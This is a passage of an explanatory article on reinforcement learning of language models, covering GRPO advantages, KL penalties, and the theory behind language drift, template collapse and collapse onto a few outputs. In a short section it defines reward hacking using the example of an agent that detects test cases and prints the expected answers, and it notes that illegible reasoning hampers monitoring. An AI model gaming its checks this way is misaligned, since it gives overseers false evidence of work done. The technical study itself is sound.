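# Off-Task Drift and Degenerate Outputs in Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents

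## How reinforcement learning trains a language agent, and how its text can go wrong

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing, then train it further to make it useful. A growing share of that further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. This method has produced models that solve hard mathematics problems and carry out long programming jobs. But models trained this way have also switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a calculation, taken up odd vocabulary, written nearly the same plan for every puzzle, and in bad cases stopped producing usable text.

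Nobody set out to reward most of this, and the causes are still disputed. Hard-to-read text is inconvenient for users. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes some who tell their models to write in simplified technical English, or who run the output through a "translator" to get plain sentences. It is also a safety problem, because developers read a model's written reasoning to see what it is about to do, and reasoning that no one can follow is little help.

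### From a text predictor to an agent

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or special markers such as the one that ends a turn. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

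An agent is a model whose text has effects outside the conversation. The policy writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The surrounding software runs the request and pastes the result into the text, and the policy continues writing. One complete attempt at a task, with all its turns and tool calls, is a rollout. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rollout as an alternating sequence of actions and responses, in which each action depends on everything that came before. In the *RAGEN* experiments (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model began each turn by writing out its reasoning (the reasoning trace, or chain of thought) and then wrote its action. Those rollouts had at most five turns, while those of commercial agents are far longer.

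The grader turns a finished rollout into a number, the reward. It may be a program that checks the result, a separate reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model instructed to act as a judge. When the grader is a program, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) added two such scores with equal weight. The accuracy score came from comparing a final answer with the known one or running submitted code against test cases, so the wording of the reasoning did not affect it. The format score went to rollouts that put their reasoning between the right pair of tags. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen that policies learn to exploit them. It did use them for general requests, where the helpfulness grader scored only the closing summary.

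### One group, worked by hand

Many current systems update the model from rewards using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the model to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in a rollout. Instead of training that network, GRPO samples several rollouts of the same task and compares each rollout's reward with their average.

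Suppose the policy attempts one programming task eight times. Four attempts pass the tests and earn a reward of 1; four fail and earn 0. The mean reward μ is 0.5. The standard deviation σ, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is also 0.5, since every reward lies exactly that far from it. The advantage of a rollout with reward R is

A = (R − μ) / σ

so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Every token that the policy wrote in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage. If a successful attempt contained the decisive correction, two wrong guesses and a needless aside about the weather, all of them get +1.

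The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep a single batch from changing the model too much, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes beyond a limit. For example, if the limit is 20 percent and a token with an advantage of +1 had a probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 earns no further reward in the objective. The updated policy then produces new rollouts and the cycle repeats, often for thousands of steps.

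An even split is only one case. For rewards of 1 and 0, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the standard deviation as σ = √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of rollouts and k the number of successes. With eight rollouts the formula gives these values:

| Successes out of 8 | σ | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
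| 0 or 8 | 0 | no update | no update |
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When only one attempt at a hard task succeeds, training strongly reinforces it, including every peculiarity of its wording. When all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, there is no learning signal because there is nothing to compare. This happens often. If the policy solves a task one time in twenty, all eight attempts fail in about two groups out of three. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would either all succeed or all fail. They also proved that the whole update moves the model from the average failed rollout towards the average successful one by an amount proportional to σ.

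Training an agent applies the same calculation to longer texts. Using GRPO, *RAGEN* gave each multi-turn rollout one total reward and assigned the resulting advantage to every token in it, so a good move in the second turn received the same advantage as a pointless one in the fourth. Determining which tokens or turns deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and the basic form of GRPO does not do it.

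### Entropy, KL divergence and the penalty

Work on drift often refers to entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Low entropy means that one outcome is nearly certain. For outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is the sum of −p log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the next word in a text can only be "so" or "wait". If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If "wait" has probability 0.9 and "so" has 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.08 bits.

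Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, is from another, Q. It is the sum of P log₂(P/Q) over all outcomes, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, gives the words "wait" and "so" a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for "wait" and 0.1 for "so". The divergence of the policy from the reference is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. The order of the distributions matters, and the divergence of the reference from the policy is 0.74 bits.

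A policy's entropy can stay the same even when its KL divergence from the original policy is large. For example, a policy that picks "so" with probability 0.9 and "wait" with probability 0.1 has the same entropy as one with those probabilities swapped, yet the divergence between them is 2.5 bits. Entropy measures only how strongly the model favours a word, so it cannot be used to detect a change in which word the model favours.

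A KL penalty uses the divergence as a brake. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, give the standard objective in one line, here with simplified symbols:

average advantage − λ₁ × KL(policy ‖ reference) + λ₂ × entropy

Training tries to maximize this total. The coefficient λ₁ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and λ₂ sets the size of an optional bonus for keeping choices varied. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token instead, which makes it part of the advantage. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, subtracts the penalty directly from the objective, so the penalty does not change the +1 and −1 in the worked example. No trainer can sum over every possible text, so the software uses the tokens the policy sampled to estimate the divergence.

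The strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty stopped counting any distance the policy had already moved. Two recipes for tool-using mathematics agents, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), omit the penalty. *AgentMath* does so to encourage exploration. Readers therefore cannot tell from "trained with GRPO" alone whether anything kept the policy near its starting point.

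### The forms that bad text takes

Language mixing means using more than one human language in a single reasoning trace. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, combined English and Chinese. Bilingual people also mix languages, and Sullivan and Koller are unsure how much language mixing counts as a departure from human language.

Shifted vocabulary is a subtler problem, in which words appear in unusual combinations or with private meanings, though a patient reader can often work out what is meant. Sullivan and Koller cite a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. What words refer to can also shift. A small model that they trained on school arithmetic confused the price of a dog, which the problem never gave, with the price of grooming it.

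A verbal tic is a word or image that recurs far more often than the subject calls for. Examples are goblins in metaphors and the word "wait", which DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to use much more often during training. The model used "wait" where it went back over its own steps, so the word may have spread along with a useful habit.

With template collapse, a term from *RAGEN-2*, each sentence may look perfectly normal. The reasoning still varies in wording but no longer depends on the input. An agent would show it if it met every maze with some rephrasing of "I should study the layout and move towards the goal". The authors make this exact by splitting the total variety of the reasoning into two parts:

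H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input, Z is the reasoning, H(Z | X) is the variety that remains in the reasoning once the input is known, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, is how much the reasoning reveals about the input. If an agent faces two equally common mazes and picks evenly between stock phrases 1 and 2 for the first and between 3 and 4 for the second, H(Z | X) and I(X; Z) are each 1 bit. If it later picks evenly between phrases 1 and 2 for both mazes, I(X; Z) drops to zero but H(Z | X) is still 1 bit, so a developer who tracked only H(Z | X) would miss the change.

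Repetition removes that variety too. In a simple gambling task, *RAGEN* found that reasoning was diverse early in training but later repeated the same fixed phrasing, a pattern it calls the Echo Trap. Gibberish is text in which a human reader can find no meaning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage that the evaluation organization METR found in the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. In it, the phrase "Ear illusions" appears alone between broken quotation marks, shortly before a businesslike remark about the final code.

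Structural collapse affects the formatting that software depends on. A complete tool call has an opening tag, a request and a closing tag. In the worst outputs that Hao and colleagues recorded, little remained except an opening tag and the marker that ends the turn, so the software had no request to run.

These forms overlap, and one trace may show several of them at once.

### Slow change and sudden breakdown

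The timing of a change can help identify its cause. Some changes build up while the reward is rising. Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero accompanied large gains in mathematics, and in *RAGEN-2* the link between input and reasoning weakened well before task success declined. Other changes appear suddenly as training breaks down. When Hao and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a tool-using model with 1.5 billion parameters, its reward fell abruptly and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply and stayed high.

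A breakdown lowers the reward, so anyone watching the reward will notice it. The reward curve gives no warning of slow change, because the reward does not fall. The two probably need different explanations. A grader that ignores wording could account for strange wording in correct answers, but not for a policy losing the ability to earn any reward.

The line between them is not always clear, because the first signs of a breakdown can be easy to miss. In one *RAGEN* run, where the agent had to cross a frozen lake, the spread of rewards within groups dropped sharply at about step 40, but the average reward held up until about step 90. Such a drop matters because GRPO depends on differences between rewards, which disappear as the rewards become alike, as the worked group shows. Hao and colleagues likewise saw stray tags begin to appear in ordinary replies before the tool calls failed.

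### Drift and gaming

Language drift occurs when a model's text moves away from ordinary human usage during training. Sullivan and Koller quantify it as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, averaged over prompts. Computing this figure would require the full probability distribution of human language, which no one has, so experiments rely on substitutes such as how well another model can follow the reasoning.

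Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward does not explicitly target it but it still becomes more or less common as training shifts probability between outputs. The needless aside about the weather would be a hitchhiker if it spread because it kept appearing in successful rollouts.

Gaming, which researchers more often call reward hacking, is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. For example, an agent is gaming if it writes a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, even if the agent's prose is clear.

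Drift is thus defined by the properties of the text, and gaming by how the text earned its reward. Neither definition involves intention, and a single output can satisfy both. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier work in which a model rewarded by a sentiment classifier learned to repeat a single token. The result was far from human language, and it scored well because of a weakness in the classifier. They exclude such cases from their own analysis and study new linguistic behaviour that remains internally coherent. Other researchers draw the boundary elsewhere, so "drift" may not mean the same thing in two papers.

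### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical proofs show what a training objective permits or rules out under stated assumptions. Sullivan and Koller prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on language drift, but their theorem does not say how much drift a practical run will produce. Controlled experiments can show causes, because researchers train the same model under different conditions and compare the results. Most of these experiments use small models because training large ones is expensive. Sullivan and Koller's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and never became as illegible as the GPT-5 passage. Soubki and colleagues combine the two methods by deriving an equation for how a trait changes from one training step to the next, then checking it against small models in training. The equation accounts for changes that have already happened but does not forecast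 how a run will go.

A training ablation removes or varies one setting, such as the KL coefficient, and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed. It can show that the setting matters in that recipe, though another model or task may respond differently. Case reports from developers cover the large models that people use and can draw on training records that outsiders never see. However, a case report usually follows a single training history with no comparison run, and the developer decides what to publish. Outside observers of leading models can establish that a kind of text occurs, and sometimes how often, but without access to the training they can seldom tell which part of it caused the text.

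## Theory: what the reward leaves free and what a KL penalty restrains

When a grader checks only the final answer, a clear solution and an unreadable one earn the same reward as long as both reach the correct answer. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller of Saarland University used this observation to prove three theorems about what the reward allows. Older mathematical results describe the policy that training would reach if it optimally balanced reward against a KL penalty.

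### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller treat a model's output as a reasoning trace z followed by an answer y, written in response to a prompt x. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The expected reward on a prompt is therefore the probability of the right answer, added up over all the traces that might precede it:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) × π(y | x, z), summed over z

How a trace reads has no effect on this sum, which depends only on how often the right answer follows. With P for the distribution of traces and answers that people would write, their measure of drift is

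LD(π) = average over prompts of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

The proofs assume only that P exists and that P and the models all give every possible text at least a tiny probability. They also define training loosely. An RLVR run is any sequence of models in which the expected reward never falls. A run of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example texts, is any sequence in which the cross-entropy with the dataset never rises. SFT minimizes this cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to an example.

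Theorem 1 states that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. For each prompt, the proof pairs the trace that people are least likely to write with the right answer. It then blends the starting model with a policy that always writes this pair, giving the added policy a weight of one half, then two thirds, then three quarters, and so on. The reward never falls below its starting value, because the added policy is always right, but the probability of every other trace shrinks towards zero. People still write those traces, so the logarithm of P/π grows without limit, and so does the drift.

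Theorem 2 states that SFT limits how far the model can drift from human language. Cross-entropy equals the dataset's fixed entropy plus the divergence KL(dataset ‖ model). If the cross-entropy never rises, neither does this divergence, so the model stays within a fixed distance of the dataset. The dataset is itself a fixed distance from human language. The proof combines the two distances using the largest ratio of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the dataset.

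By Theorem 3, for any cap on drift there is a looser cap under which the best attainable reward is strictly higher. A policy that always gives the right answer has infinite drift, because people sometimes give other answers and this policy never does. Blending a little of this policy into the best policy under the cap raises the reward. The blend must therefore exceed the cap, since no policy within the cap can earn more than the best one. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot limit drift without also limiting reward, and that readable reasoning may therefore reduce performance.

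### How much the theorems establish

None of these proofs models an actual training algorithm. The sequence in Theorem 1 may jump from the starting model to any of the blends in one step, and nothing in the argument implies that GRPO is likely to reach one. Sullivan and Koller accept this. They hold that RLVR permits drift but does not cause it, and that a particular SFT run may drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

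The limit in Theorem 2 is also weaker than it sounds. If just one human solution is a million times rarer in the dataset than among the solutions people write, the proof's upper bound exceeds 1.4 million bits. The theorem also holds for any dataset that gives every text nonzero probability, including one that is mostly gibberish, which SFT would teach the model to imitate.

A more serious difficulty lies in the definition of drift. KL(P ‖ π) is large when the model rarely writes something that people often write. It barely rises when the model often writes something that people almost never write. Suppose people begin a step of reasoning with "so" and "hence" equally often, while one model chooses "hence" once in a million times. A second model writes exactly as people do nine times out of ten, and otherwise emits a nonsense string that people produce once in a million times. The two orders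 of the divergence rank these models differently:

| Model | KL(human ‖ model), the definition of drift | KL(model ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always "so", perfectly readable | 8.97 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Nonsense one time in ten | 0.15 bits | 1.52 bits |

By this definition, the readable model has drifted about sixty times as far as the one that produces nonsense. If the readable model gave "hence" zero probability, its drift would be infinite.

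The proof of Theorem 1 depends on this property. Every line of the proof would still hold with the most human trace in place of the least human one. A model that answered each prompt with the single most natural human solution would then count as infinitely drifted. The informal point still holds, because the reward does leave the trace free, but infinite drift in this sense does not imply that the text would be hard to read.

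Theorem 3 has a related weakness, because a policy can satisfy it by changing only its answers, not its traces. Suppose people write sound solutions but miscopy the answer one time in ten. A model that writes the same traces and miscopies one time in a hundred has a drift of 0.21 bits. If it miscopies one time in a million, the drift is 1.52 bits. A cap of 1.6 bits would therefore allow an accuracy of 99.9999 percent with every trace still in ordinary human language. The theorem remains true, since a looser cap would allow slightly higher accuracy, but the extra reward is less than one part in a million. Sullivan and Koller concede part of this weakness, acknowledging that they have not established how steeply attainable reward rises with drift on real tasks.

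They reply that on a problem people usually get wrong, most human traces lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept those traces and answered correctly would be giving the words a new meaning, which is also a kind of drift. This is a fair description of such a model, but a model could also earn the reward by writing only the rare correct solutions that a gifted mathematician would write. P includes these solutions because it gives every text some probability. The model's traces would then be unusual for their quality and still readable. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Theorem 3 may explain why rewards for consistent language have reduced accuracy, but they have not yet tested the theorem by experiment.

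### The optimum under a KL penalty

The theorems leave out the KL penalty, which many training recipes include. Its effect has an exact solution. Write β for the coefficient of the penalty, R(y) for the reward of a whole text y, and π_ref for the reference model, and leave aside any entropy bonus. Training then maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Taking β outside and putting the reward inside the logarithm gives

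J(π) = β Σ π(y) log[π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / π(y)]

The numerator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it may not add up to 1. Dividing by its total, Z, turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes π* as an updated belief, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the same result for an agent's whole trajectory, so it applies to multi-turn rollouts as well as single answers.

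Z disappears when one compares two texts, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a model can solve a problem with a trace in English or with one that mixes English and Chinese. The reference model gives the mixed trace a probability of 1 percent, and the grader scores it 0.1 higher, perhaps 0.9 against 0.8. The optimum then depends heavily on β:

| β | The odds of the mixed trace grow by a factor of | Its probability at the optimum |
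|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.04 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

The mixed trace becomes the more likely one once β falls below about 0.022. *DeepSeekMath* uses a coefficient of 0.04, which is above this threshold, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001, which is far below it. But if the two traces earn equal rewards, the exponent is zero and the odds stay at 1 to 99 for any β.

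Real runs match these figures only roughly. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which doubles every reward difference when the standard deviation is 0.5. Training also normally stops before it reaches an optimum. Replacing the reference model during training compounds the effect, so ten rounds at β = 0.1, each run to its optimum, would change the odds as much as one round at β = 0.01.

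The edge of 0.1 in the example is a difference between the scores of two particular texts. A difference of ten percentage points in success rate has a much smaller effect when each text earns either 1 or 0. This effect can be calculated using *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all its wrong outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to total 1.

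Suppose mixed-language traces make up 1 percent of the reference model's attempts and succeed 60 percent of the time, while English traces succeed 50 percent of the time. After filtering, mixed traces make up 1.2 percent of the remaining traces, and no choice of β can raise that share further. On a very hard problem, mixed traces might succeed 10 percent of the time and English ones 0.1 percent. Filtering then raises the mixed share from 1 percent to about half. So with a grader that only marks answers right or wrong, the optimum shifts sharply towards an unusual way of writing only where the usual way almost always fails.

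Dymetman also calculates how far a policy must move from the reference model to always be right. If the reference model is right with probability A, the nearest such policy has a divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) of log₂(1/A), which is 1 bit when A is 50 percent and 3.3 bits when A is 10 percent. Sullivan and Koller use the opposite order, which would be KL(π_ref ‖ π) if the reference model stood in for human language. The same policy would then have infinite drift, because it never writes the wrong answers that the reference model sometimes writes. The infinity in Theorem 3 therefore comes from the order of the divergence, and a developer who used the order in a KL penalty would measure only a few bits.

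How much a KL penalty restrains a model depends on the model's starting accuracy as well as the coefficient β. Dymetman calculates that a model that starts at 10 percent accuracy needs a β of 0.23 to reach 90 percent at the optimum, while one that starts at 50 percent needs 0.45.

### What the penalty cannot do

A KL penalty discourages departure from the reference model, whether or not that model writes well. A reference model trained on text in many languages assigns some probability to switching between them, and the penalty preserves that probability. If earlier training left the reference model with a verbal tic, the penalty will help to keep that too.

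The penalty also limits the total departure, but not where in the text it occurs. The divergence for a whole text is a sum over its tokens. In the earlier example of "wait" and "so", moving from even odds to 0.9 and 0.1 added 0.53 bits, so a change of that size at each of 1,000 positions adds 530 bits. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues from this that a KL penalty protects reasoning from collapse, since a policy that deviates at a fixed share of positions incurs a penalty proportional to the length of the trace.

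That argument assumes that the deviation is spread through the text, but a change of language can be concentrated at one point. Suppose that at some point in a trace the reference model would switch to Chinese with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A policy that always switches there adds about 10 bits to the KL divergence. Once the text is in Chinese, the reference model would also continue in Chinese, so the remaining tokens add almost nothing. Settling on one stock opening adds little for the same reason. Each stray symbol, however, adds substantially to the divergence, because the reference model assigns it a low probability. A KL penalty should therefore restrain gibberish better than language mixing or fixed templates.

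*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the KL divergence into two parts, the entropy of the policy and the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the policy's text. Subtracting a KL penalty therefore rewards variety as well as plausibility. In an early attempt to use the penalty against drift, *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) used a model pretrained on image captions as the reference. Adding the penalty made both task performance and language quality worse than in the baseline, which the paper attributes to the entropy part. Using only the log-probability part beat the baseline on both measures, though it left more drift than the paper's own method.

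### Collapse onto a few outputs

Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even with a flawless grader, because variety does not raise expected reward. They present the KL penalty as the remedy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* goes further and offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, on the ground that π* gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference model can produce.

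GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue nearly the opposite. With β at 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward text by about 10⁴³. The lower-reward text keeps a nonzero probability, but this offers little practical protection because the model will effectively never produce it. When rewards are equal, the optimum preserves whatever imbalance the reference model had, so a correct but rare solution stays rare. They conclude that in both cases low diversity is the correct solution to the developer's objective, and the formula supports that conclusion.

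Their main demonstration for language models is harder to interpret. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to print either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both numbers equally. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. But at the optimum, equal rewards should leave the odds of each number unchanged from the starting model. The optimum therefore can't explain why a run went from favouring one number to printing only that number, let alone why any run ended on 2.

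The missing cause may be the way training approaches the optimum. Suppose there are three possible texts. A is right and has probability 0.4, B is right and has probability 0.1, and C is wrong and has probability 0.5. The policy stores one adjustable score per text and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. A plain policy-gradient step changes each score by the text's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, which is 0.5 here. With a step size of 1, A's score rises by 0.20 and B's by only 0.05. The odds of A over B go from 4 to about 4.6, although both texts earned the same reward. Further steps widen the gap. A real run learns from a limited number of samples, so one text can gain a lead by chance, and that lead can grow in the same way.

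This calculation contains no KL term, which fits the view in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that maximizing expected reward pushes the policy toward collapse and the KL penalty only opposes it. To counter this, the paper divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of correct texts that are unlikely under the reference model, by just enough to make all correct texts equally probable at the optimum. With that change, many of their runs printed 1 and 2 almost equally often.

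Dymetman finds that collapse can also occur when the model cannot represent the ideal policy. His toy model writes sequences of three symbols from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the third. The easiest way to be correct is to repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2 the policy put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one of them. The filtered model would have given almost half its probability to the other six correct sequences.

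Large language models can represent far more than this toy model. Still, Dymetman saw collapse at small β even after he gave the policy access to both earlier symbols, because early training steps drove it towards a single sequence before it could approach the filtered model. Starting from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the problem. He describes the general argument as a qualitative prediction that isn't guaranteed to hold for every model.

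All these mechanisms make text less varied, which could help explain verbal tics and formulaic plans. They do not explain unreadable text, unless such text already scores well or became more likely than the alternatives early in training.

### RL's Razor and the role of novel tasks

The formula for π* applies only when the KL penalty is used, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes, and many RLVR recipes leave the penalty out. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that even without the penalty, models tend to stay close to where they started.

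They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used SFT, and others used GRPO with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks to measure forgetting. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained with GRPO had lost almost none of their earlier ability, while those trained with SFT had lost a good deal of it.

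Forgetting correlated with the divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence alone accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in the language models. The measure has the same form as Sullivan and Koller's drift, with the starting model in place of human language.

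Shenfeld and colleagues trace the effect to the source of the training texts. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples, so it reweights what the model already tends to write. SFT moves the model towards texts from other sources, which may be very different from its own. To rule out learning from failures as the cause, they tried a version of reinforcement learning that used only the successes, and it behaved much like GRPO. A method that learned from failures but used outside examples behaved like SFT.

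They support this with a theorem for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to a policy that is always right and, among all such policies the model can represent, has the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). If the model can represent every distribution, this policy is Dymetman's filtered model, reached without a KL penalty.

The argument treats training as alternating between two exact steps, keeping only the correct samples and then refitting the policy to them. In the three-text example, this gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, preserving their odds of 4 to 1, which the plain gradient step did not do. The theorem also assumes that mixing two policies the model can represent always yields another it can represent, or a similar condition, and neural networks do not generally satisfy this. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, but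 they measured retained abilities and not the readability of reasoning, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

RL's Razor seems to count against the idea that RLVR produces strange language. Sullivan and Koller try to reconcile the two by distinguishing familiar tasks from novel ones. If the starting model can already solve a task some of the time, the nearest solution is to do more of what already works, so the language should hardly change. If the task is novel, the model has to find new behaviour. They propose that new ways of writing can then arise along with new ways of solving problems, because nothing in the reward favours ordinary wording in the trace. Their experiments on school arithmetic offer some support, with more drift in the two models for which the task was novel.

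The arithmetic of the filtered model fits the first half of this proposal. Even the always-correct policy closest to the starting model can be far from it. The distance is 1 bit when half of the starting model's attempts succeed, and about 10 bits when one in 1,000 does.

The second half needs a further assumption, because the distance could come entirely from better mathematics written in plain English. The language itself changes only if either odd wording correlates with success on hard problems, as when filtering raised the share of mixed-language traces from 1 percent to half, or the training algorithm reinforces wording that happened to be present when an attempt succeeded.

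## Theory: how credit assignment spreads habits that nobody rewarded

Basic GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so it can reinforce wording that appeared in successful attempts without contributing to their success. In the worked group, the four successes have an advantage of +1 and the four failures have −1. Suppose the phrase "as the saying goes" appears in three of the successes and one of the failures, without affecting any result. Its advantages sum to 3 × (+1) + 1 × (−1) = +2, so the update makes the phrase more likely.

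Such luck is common. If the phrase has an even chance of appearing in any rollout, its net push is +2 or more in about one group in seven, and −2 or less equally often. A long rollout has many incidental features of this kind. With 1,000 independent features, a single group would push about 145 of them up by at least 2. Only habits that vary between rollouts can gain this way. A phrase that appears in all eight receives +4 from the successes and −4 from the failures, so its net push is zero.

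### When luck averages out

With more rollouts, pushes due to chance shrink relative to those due to a real correlation with success. Over 100 groups of eight, the total push on the irrelevant phrase averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 14. A phrase that appears in 60 percent of successes and 40 percent of failures gets an average push of +0.8 per group, or +80 over the 100 groups. Enough sampling therefore filters out coincidences, but not a phrase that regularly accompanies success without contributing to it.

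Long tasks slow the averaging down. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, note that one attempt at a household task in the text game ALFWorld can take 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and needs every step to be right, succeeds in 77 percent of five-step tasks but only 8 percent of 50-step tasks. At the 8 percent rate, about half of all groups of eight contain no success and provide no signal. Most of the other groups contain exactly one success, and all 20,000 or so of its tokens receive an advantage of +2.65. A habit that appears in one rollout of such a group has a one in eight chance of receiving +2.65, and otherwise receives −0.38. These advantages average to zero, but in each such group a single attempt determines which habits are reinforced.

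Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a large open-weight model for programming and other agent work. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but in roughly one training step out of five, at least one rollout had run for more than six hours. The company still collected over 100 million rollouts in four weeks. With that many rollouts, a widespread habit is more likely to come from a steady association with reward than from coincidence, unless it took hold very early or on a rare kind of task.

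If the irrelevant phrase becomes more common by luck, it has no tendency to return to its old frequency, because the expected push from the reward is still zero. Neutral genes can spread through a small population in much the same way. A KL penalty would pull the phrase's probability back towards its value under the reference model.

### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes natural selection. Soubki and colleagues use it to describe how a trait changes as training reweights a model's outputs. They give the example of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats and floppy ears.

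For a language model, the population consists of prompts paired with outputs. Let P(y) be the probability of a pair y before an update and P′(y) its probability afterwards. Let s(y) be the pair's trait score, for instance 1 if the output contains the word "goblin" and 0 if it does not. The trait level T is the average score, E[s], under the old probabilities. The weight

ω(y) = P′(y) / P(y)

records how much more or less likely the update made the pair. Its average under the old probabilities is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. The score of a pair may also change during the update, from s to s + Δs. The new trait level is then

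T′ = Σ P′(y) [s(y) + Δs(y)] = E[ω s] + E[ω Δs]

Subtracting the old level, E[s], leaves E[ω s] − E[s] from the unchanged scores. Since E[ω] = 1, this equals E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s], which is the definition of the covariance of ω and s. So

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

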